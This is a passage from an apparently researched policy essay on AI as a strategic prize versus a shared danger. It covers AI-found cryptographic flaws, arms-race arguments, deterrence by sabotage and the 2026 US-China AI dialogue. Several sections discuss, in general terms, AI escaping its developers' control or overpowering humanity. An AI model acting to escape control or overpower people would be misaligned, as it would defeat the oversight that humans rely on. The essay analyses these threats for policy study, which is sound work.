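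That program did a single job. A general-purpose model can write software, carry out long projects and reason about biology, and training that improves one of these abilities often improves the others. Companies will pay more for a model that can work for days without supervision, but people would find it harder to notice if that model did something they didn't want. Models that are better at programming also make cyberattacks easier. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

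Developers can separate the prize from the hazard to some extent. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they withhold some models from the public. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can speed up science without being able to run a company or plan an attack. But refusals only limit what customers can do. The company that trained the model still has the dangerous ability, as does any government or thief that obtains an unrestricted copy.

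### Weaknesses in the internet's codes

Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it, is a good example. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. One such problem is recovering two large prime numbers from their product, which can be practically impossible even though a computer can multiply them in an instant. If somebody finds a much faster way to solve such a problem, every system that depends on its difficulty becomes less secure at once.

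In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected any system in use.

On 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. They had told the US government,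 and they withheld their methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Banks, hospitals and governments rely on encryption, so a practical attack on it would endanger people in every country. The same attack would be very valuable to an intelligence service, which could secretly read its rivals' messages, including old ones. The NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (NSA, 2026).

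An intelligence service that learns of a software weakness can have it repaired, which protects everyone, or keep it secret and use it. The NSA exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

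This time the government told the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which would make the weaknesses useless. It also tried to control further discoveries. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances and a "first look" at significant findings. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

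A request based on national security therefore persuaded three competing companies to stop research, but only one kind of research. Seeing the discoveries first would also let the NSA exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. The officials' fear of theft shows that they see the discoveries as a national asset as well as a danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the officials about who should decide, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

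Secrecy may not preserve the advantage for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a capable laboratory elsewhere could find them too. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had argued more hopefully that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking old algorithms, because the world was already replacing them.

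Weak encryption would not kill everyone, so the case shows the link between prize and hazard better than it shows a threat to human survival. It also had an unusually good remedy, since cryptographers had already prepared substitutes for another reason. Even those substitutes are open to some doubt. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that earlier that week Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

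### Which gains states could share

AI offers several prizes, and they differ most in how exclusive they are and how easily a state could have them without the hazard.

| Hoped-for gain | Could rivals share it? | Could a state have it without the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Mostly, although countries compete over chips and exports | Partly, through specialized or less autonomous systems |
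| Science and medicine | Yes, once researchers publish their results | Partly, but some biological knowledge also helps people make weapons |
| Secret intelligence | No, because a rival that learns of a weakness will repair it | Hardly, because the ability to find flaws is what makes it dangerous |
| Military superiority | No, because it consists of being ahead | Hardly, because its purpose is to overpower others |

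A treaty that guaranteed every member access to AI for medicine and ordinary business could offer the same kind of exchange as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it would be harder to enforce, because the owner of a general-purpose model can put it to a new use by giving it new instructions, while a power reactor cannot become a bomb overnight.

The gains from AI also come before any catastrophe would. Customers already pay for AI, and companies, investors and armed forces are organizing themselves around it, which makes it harder to give up. Extinction is still a forecast, as the nuclear arms race was when Bohr warned of it in 1944.

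### A ladder with a fatal rung

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward than the last, but one of them kills everyone, and nobody knows which. In their online supplement, they make the same point with imaginary nuclear power plants that earn more profit the further their operators enrich the uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment a plant ignites the atmosphere.

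Suppose each advance in AI doubles a company's income and carries a 2% chance of killing everyone. Many people would be tempted to take one more step. Ten steps would multiply the company's income by about 1,000 and carry an 18% chance of killing everyone. Surviving the first nine would feel reassuring, but it would be weak evidence that the tenth was safe, because it would happen 83% of the time even at this level of danger. Each successful step would also make the company richer and make the people who had warned against it look foolish.

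Like AI companies, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay. But the students saved only a little money by taking the risk, while the companies make money by building more capable systems.

The ladder comparison assumes that climbers can't test a rung before stepping on it. But AI might cause limited accidents first, and people could learn from them. Better safety methods could also make the higher rungs less dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to overpower humanity differs from the weaker ones developers can practise on, and that if the developers' methods fail on that system, nobody gets a second attempt. This reply is stronger if AI reaches that point suddenly, because slower progress would leave more time to notice that the methods were becoming less effective.

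### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve one another so quickly that they would soon become superintelligent. They would then compress decades of progress in military technology into a few years, so a country one or two years ahead in AI could end up a generation ahead in weapons.

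He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better sensors and guided weapons destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks and lost only a few dozen of its own. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because AI could help find its submarines and missile launchers or shoot down its missiles. He wrote that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". He wanted the United States to build superintelligence first and use part of its lead to make AI safe. If a dictatorship were only a few months behind, the United States would have no time to spare for that.

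Aschenbrenner thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected the US government to be running its own project by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2026 private companies still ran the leading laboratories, although the government was already asking them to stop some of their work. He was not alone in wanting a military lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as hoping that a coalition of democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

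*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists several doubts about such a lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent enemy. Others expect any advantage to be brief because spies will steal it. Even brilliant designs take time to procure and manufacture.

Leaders may act on the possibility anyway. AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. A government that wrongly believes its nuclear forces are about to become useless may be quick to fire them in a crisis.

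### Rivals with a reason to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously and conclude that rivals would act before anyone gained one. They distinguish two levels of military gain. At the lower level, which they call *subnuclear dominance*, a state could overpower its enemies in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. At the higher level, a *strategic monopoly*, even nuclear weapons would no longer protect its enemies.

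Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried for a strategic monopoly, others would have reason to stop it. If it kept control of its AI, they would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, the system could threaten every country. Rivals could secretly degrade the training of a model, hack a data centre or, in the last resort, bomb it. If each state knows its rivals can do this, none will openly attempt a monopoly. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the position of the AI powers.

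This restraint would come from each government protecting itself, without any appeal to humanity. The prize would become unattainable because everyone else feared it. The same paper recommends that states keep AI chips away from terrorists and compete by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces, so competition for the lesser prizes would continue.

The threat of sabotage works only if governments can monitor their rivals' AI projects and damage them in time. Barnett and Scher point out that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the project. After the cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the security around their most capable models. That makes theft harder, but if it also keeps out foreign intelligence services, it weakens the threat of sabotage.

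It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI becomes more capable gradually, as companies train one model after another. A government that waited for proof could act too late, while one that acted early might bomb a commercial data centre and start the war that the threat of attack was supposed to prevent.

### Can anyone win?

Katzke and Futerman argued in December 2024 that the case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

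The first is war, since an informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or thought it could win the race itself. But the argument depends on rivals understanding the stakes, a project of that size would be hard to hide, and the racing state couldn't be sure of beating a rival that expected to win.

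The second danger is loss of control. AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability, which is when developers would find control hardest. Finally, whoever commanded such a system within the winning country would have unprecedented power over everyone else there, which would probably destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

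Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, as in the version of the two-state game where each state does best by copying its rival. If so, a reliable way to check that nobody is building superintelligence would be enough to keep both states from trying.

They expect checking to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This has since become harder to believe, because the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses came from companies that sell general-purpose AI to the public. An inspector would have struggled to tell whether the models belonged to a civilian or a military project.

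The argument about control also holds without any assumption about rivals. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), the researcher Katja Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person considers sprinting in case somebody else does. If the ice breaks, the fastest runner drowns with the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

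Supporters of a race can argue that control is a matter of degree, and that a state benefits from each system it builds until it builds one it can't control. They can also accept that they might lose control but think a rival's victory more likely. A president who saw a 5% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of a rival winning would not find the race self-defeating, especially if he considered defeat nearly as bad as extinction.

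### Inventing first or adopting widely

Other sceptics doubt that being first matters so much, even if AI stays under control. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. He finds that power shifted to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that these often weren't the countries that dominated the newest industry.

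In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools across many industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow process by which people and organizations adopt those products. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because owners replaced only the steam engine. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor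 expect AI to follow a similar pattern, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous.

If they are right, a few months' lead in the laboratory matters little, and a government would gain more by training its workforce than by cutting safety tests. The prize would also be less exclusive, since one country's hospitals can adopt AI without making another's worse. Katzke and Futerman accept much of this for AI that matches human ability, but they treat the sudden arrival of superintelligence as a possible exception.

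One reply is that the effects of AI might not depend on people first learning how to use it. A machine that can do a whole job requires less reorganization of work than the electric motor did, and it could help with that reorganization. Ding's cases also all involve technologies that couldn't improve themselves.

Some advantages do not depend on wide adoption. During the Second World War, British code-breaking needed a few thousand people working in secret, not the involvement of the wider economy. The discoveries of 2026 offer the same kind of advantage. One agency with one model could exploit a weakness in encryption, but the defence depends on practically everyone adopting it, so slow adoption favours an attacker who moves first. The NSA warns that some equipment has cryptography built in so deeply that owners may have to replace the hardware.

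Wide adoption would create a different obstacle to restraint. Once hospitals, banks and armies depended on AI, a government that wanted to halt it would face the kind of opposition that protects fossil fuels, whereas few people would miss a secret superintelligence project. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect less of a race, but their accounts are also compatible with a heavy dependence on AI that would be hard to reverse.

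### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones leaves out rivalry and asks how much danger a society should accept if AI makes everyone richer. In his simplest model, the society chooses how many years, *T*, to use AI. During those years, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. The society then stops using AI and keeps what it has gained. Its chance of surviving is e^(−0.01*T*).

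One more year of AI brings extra consumption but puts everyone's life at risk. The society should therefore keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk (here 10 ÷ 1 = 10) exceeds the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for Americans today. It increases as they get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

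How quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they consume more makes a big difference. Economists often assume that when people's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them. Under a more cautious assumption, it is worth a quarter as much.

| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Annual risk | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
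|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1% | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| Either | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

At an annual risk of 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, so the society never starts. In a fuller version of the model, where society faces the danger only once, Jones finds that the more cautious society would accept a risk of only a few per cent for faster growth alone, but roughly 25% to 30% if AI also halved the death rate, because it would then be weighing lives saved against lives risked.

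These figures show how the choice depends on the assumptions, but they do not estimate the actual danger. Nobody knows the annual risk, and it would probably change as AI became more powerful. The simple version also assumes that society can stop using AI at any time, and it gives extinction no extra weight for the generations who would never be born.

Above all, Jones's society has no enemies, so everything it gains from AI makes people better off. A government in a race also values being ahead. Suppose it values that lead as much as another 5 percentage points of annual growth, and AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year. If an extra dollar loses half its value when consumption doubles, Jones's society would refuse to use AI at all, but this government would use it for ten years and accept an 18% chance of extinction to gain a lead that is worth nothing to humanity as a whole.

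## Artificial intelligence in government texts and US-China talks

Governments publish strategies, orders and accounts of summits in which officials explain what they think AI threatens and whom they want to protect, but they don't publish how much risk of catastrophe they would accept for a lead in AI. Two groups of researchers have analysed such texts systematically. The 2026 agreements between the United States and China also make it possible to compare what the two governments say about the danger with what they have given up to reduce it.

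### Rivals and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American "speech acts", meaning government documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They classed a text as threat-based if it used threat language and called for urgent action, usually against a named enemy. A risk-based text discussed the underlying causes of harm and proposed ordinary tools such as regulation, much as in riskification.

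The clearest contrast was between the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, and President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt mainly with risks and rules. Congress set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired it.

| Share of all codes in the document | Commission's report | 2023 executive order |
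|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

"Risk" accounted for another 42% of the codes in Biden's order. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security was at the other extreme, with "militarization" alone accounting for almost 44% of its codes.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think officials' language depends largely on their institution's job. Congress had asked the commission about national security, so the commission's attention to rivals is unsurprising. They also found more threat-based texts from Donald Trump's first term and more risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 on the government's own use of AI didn't fit the pattern.

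Scientists and technical organizations mostly named humanity as the thing in danger. Researchers from China and the West met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In joint statements, they warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but asked for research and international rules rather than emergency powers. The one-sentence 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war was closer to a classic securitizing move. Exceptions included Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which aimed to protect the "free world" from China.

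The counts of codes that appeared together suggest that officials and experts rarely combined the two narratives in one passage.

| Code | Times it appeared with "catastrophic" | Times it appeared with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |
| Benefit | 5 | 0 |

Passages about military uses of AI often named an adversary, but none mentioned catastrophe. The last row does not fit well with the argument about prizes, since one might expect officials who wanted AI mainly as an advantage over a rival to mention benefits and adversaries together. The most likely explanation is that "benefit" covered areas such as medicine and economic growth, while military advantage came under "militarization". All these numbers are small, and they depend on which 25 texts the researchers chose and how long those texts were.

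Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells doubt that a government's choice between protecting the nation and protecting humanity determines what it does next. A government worried that terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen could require safeguards that protect every country. If it made companies guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, to stop China from copying them, it would also keep the weights from terrorists. But fear of a rival could also make a government less cautious, or even lead it to attack another country's data centres. The fourth premise of the argument about prizes, that states neglect humanity when they describe the danger as national, therefore holds for only some measures.

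### "Safety" in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Governments may also fail to cooperate because they use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this idea on official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The texts cover 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

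Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which words appeared together. It then scored each pair by comparing how often the words appeared together with how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means they appear together no more often than chance, and 1 means they always appear together. If two words each appear in 10% of the windows and appear together in 5% of all windows, five times what chance would produce, the score is about 0.54.

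| | Words closest to "safety" | Most influential terms | What the government regulates, according to Guo and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, the bodies that carry it out | A product to certify before sale |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance | A system to test and improve in each sector |
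| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling | A service whose output could disturb social order |

The Chinese word in the last row, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so Chinese and American officials could sign the same statement about "AI safety" and expect different things from it. Guo and Zhang call this problem *structural incommensurability* and think goodwill alone can't solve it.

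The European result is based on far more evidence than the American one. Each time a word appears in a text, it falls within 15 overlapping windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall within exactly 15 windows, which suggests that each appears only once, while "health" falls within 975 in the European texts. Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a study that relies on it provides little evidence about the government that negotiated with China in 2026.

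Guo and Zhang go too far when they conclude that jurisdictions can't be competing over a single asset because they regulate different things. Two governments can regulate chatbots for different reasons and still compete for the same chips. But the study offers an explanation for failed talks that doesn't depend on AI being a strategic prize. There is no agreed definition of an AI system that is out of control, whereas the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals they wanted to control.

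### What the texts cannot show

Neither study can show why officials chose their words. Nixon publicly cited the danger to mankind as his reason for giving up biological weapons, and historians know his other reasons only because aides kept records that governments later released. No comparable records on AI are public. An official could sincerely fear both extinction and China, and write about extinction for a scientific audience and China for a defence committee. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not enforce.

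Text analysis also can't show whether an audience is persuaded, which securitization depends on. Researchers could help study this by randomly assigning people to receive a message about either a race with China or a danger to humanity, then asking how much they would slow AI development to make it safer. No published survey experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have compared these two messages directly.

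The most closely related study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Warnings can therefore change people's opinions, at least briefly. But none of the headlines weighed the danger against a rival's progress, and in Sears's theory the leaders of the great powers are the most important audience.

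### The American plan and the Chinese proposals

In July 2025, the United States and China published plans for AI within three days of each other. The White House's *Winning the Race*, released on 23 July, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. In a quotation at the front, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommends more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips.

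The same plan took some dangers seriously. It called for the government to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also recommended screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA, and more research into how AI models work, because their own developers understand them poorly. The plan's reason for this research was that armed forces will find it hard to use a model where lives are at stake if nobody can predict how it will behave. People who fear extinction worry that the same gap in understanding could cause humanity to lose control of AI, but the plan treated it mainly as an obstacle to using AI for strategic advantage.

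The administration did not want an international body to deal with these dangers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

By contrast, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity" and that AI must always remain under human control. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for global AI governance the same day. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with talks between China and the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

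China would also gain from much of what it proposes in humanity's name. The 2023 initiative opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and Beijing sees American chip controls in those terms. Many developing countries support China at the UN, where Washington would have less influence than in direct talks. At home, China pursued AI's strategic benefits as eagerly as any other country. A month after Li's speech, the government set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, including over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

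Each government proposed restraint mainly for the other, as in the Baruch and Gromyko plans of 1946. The United States wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and China wanted the United States to stop withholding them. Neither proposal would have required the government making it to build less capable AI.

### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI under Biden, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of the Geneva talks followed.

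Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that during the preparations, a memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Some supporters of the talks also had competitive motives. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, describes former officials who valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

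The two sides held their first exchange in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents.

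Their announcements were nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

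"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the name. China's government kept writing "AI". The name is confusing because researchers such as Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" for a machine far beyond human ability, which doesn't yet exist. Governments could therefore hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about deepfakes and drones without discussing the danger that most worries these researchers.

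Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," but neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what it would have to disclose (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

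### Waiting for the November round

The post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three specific problems China hoped to discuss in November. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the next round would take up specific problems.

The two sides would first try to agree on what counts as a major risk and when a model is seriously out of control. If they can't, no further coordination is possible, according to the post. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Lastly, China wanted to bring more countries into the discussion.

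This agenda partly supports Guo and Zhang, since it begins with definitions. It also shows that the negotiators treat differing definitions as a problem they can solve.

Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the November round had taken place. On 8 October, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman for a date and was referred to other departments, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in preparing the agreement, said that the coming Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption with Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as planned for November. Abiri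 wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The United States and China have held at least one meeting of the dialogue, in September. The dialogue's only published result is the decision to continue it and set up the incident channel. A quiet meeting in late November remains possible.

### The pledge in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, the day they and Putin issued their statement on nuclear war. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's appeal to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

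Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge's wording is loose enough that an officer who takes ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets would count as involved in the decision, and a government could argue that one drone strike isn't a major action. The promise would change little for the United States, because Pentagon policy has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012.

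In one interview, Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do" with the promise to keep people involved, but also that American laboratories had to stay ahead. He considered their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. In his speech ten days earlier, he had described the task as reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

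The competition continued that week. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers could rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

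Chip controls fit both narratives. If China is likely to build dangerous AI carelessly, slowing it protects everyone. But the controls protect the American lead whether or not Chinese AI is dangerous, and they give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will lose a way to slow Chinese AI, one it might later want to use in negotiations.

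### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

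The accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027.

The accord is a form of riskification because it relies on audits and company procedures and names no enemy. A government that cared only about speed would have had little reason to ask for auditors, so the accord is evidence against the simplest claim about AI as a strategic prize, that a race leaves no room for precaution. But companies can accept auditors without giving up any capability, and because the commitment is voluntary, they can leave if auditing begins to slow them down. The accord also applies only to American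 companies, so a company asked by an auditor to delay could reply that its Chinese competitors faced no such demand.

### Does the prize still govern policy?

Two readings fit much of this record. The sceptical one is that both governments still want above all to be ahead, and talk about shared danger because doing so requires them to give up almost nothing. Neither has agreed to limit the size, abilities or military use of its most advanced models, apart from keeping a person involved. The United States tightened its chip controls days before its president discussed AI with Xi. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

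On the more hopeful reading, the two rivals have begun to treat some of the danger as shared. At the UN in September 2025, the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI. A year later it had agreed to discuss AI's risks with China, its main competitor, and to report serious incidents. Reporting an incident could put a government at a disadvantage, because it would have to admit a failure to its rival and might reveal a model the rival knew nothing about. The two sides also expect to exchange methods for testing models, which could help each other build better ones.

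But two countries can set up an incident channel and still race each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages passed between their leaders. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, and the two countries signed a partial test ban that August. Even so, the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

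Safety talks could even make a race more tempting. In the version of the two-state game where the chance of catastrophe is 15% with one builder and 20% with two, each state does best by copying its rival. If sharing safety methods halved both chances, states that were going to build anyway would be better off, because each would expect −10 instead of −20. But states that had trusted each other enough to hold back would now be tempted to build, because a state building alone could expect 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 instead of the 0 it gets from restraint. If both gave in, each would end up with −10 instead of 0. Since both countries are building AI as fast as they can, the first case is closer to the truth, and the talks are probably worth having.

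The two readings may also be true of different dangers. Neither government gains anything if a model escapes its developers or helps a terrorist make a pathogen, so both can try to prevent that purely out of national interest. But in military superiority and secret intelligence, one side's gain is the other's loss. The agreements of 2026 follow this division fairly closely. They cover accidents, testing and autonomous attacks, and leave each side free to seek every advantage AI might bring.

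On this evidence, the promise of power still determines how fast the two governments want AI to develop, but shared danger has begun to influence how they handle accidents. That change is real but recent, and they could easily reverse it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time. A report of a real accident through the new channel would be better evidence of a shared sense of danger than another joint statement about human control.

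## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases by the four properties of a prize. A question mark follows each judgement that people seriously dispute.

| Case | Size of the prize | Exclusive? | Before the harm? | Possible without the hazard? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Large | Yes | Yes | No | No international control, then an arms race |
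| Nuclear weapons since 1968 | Large (?) | Partly | Yes | No | Few new nuclear states, some limits, no abolition |
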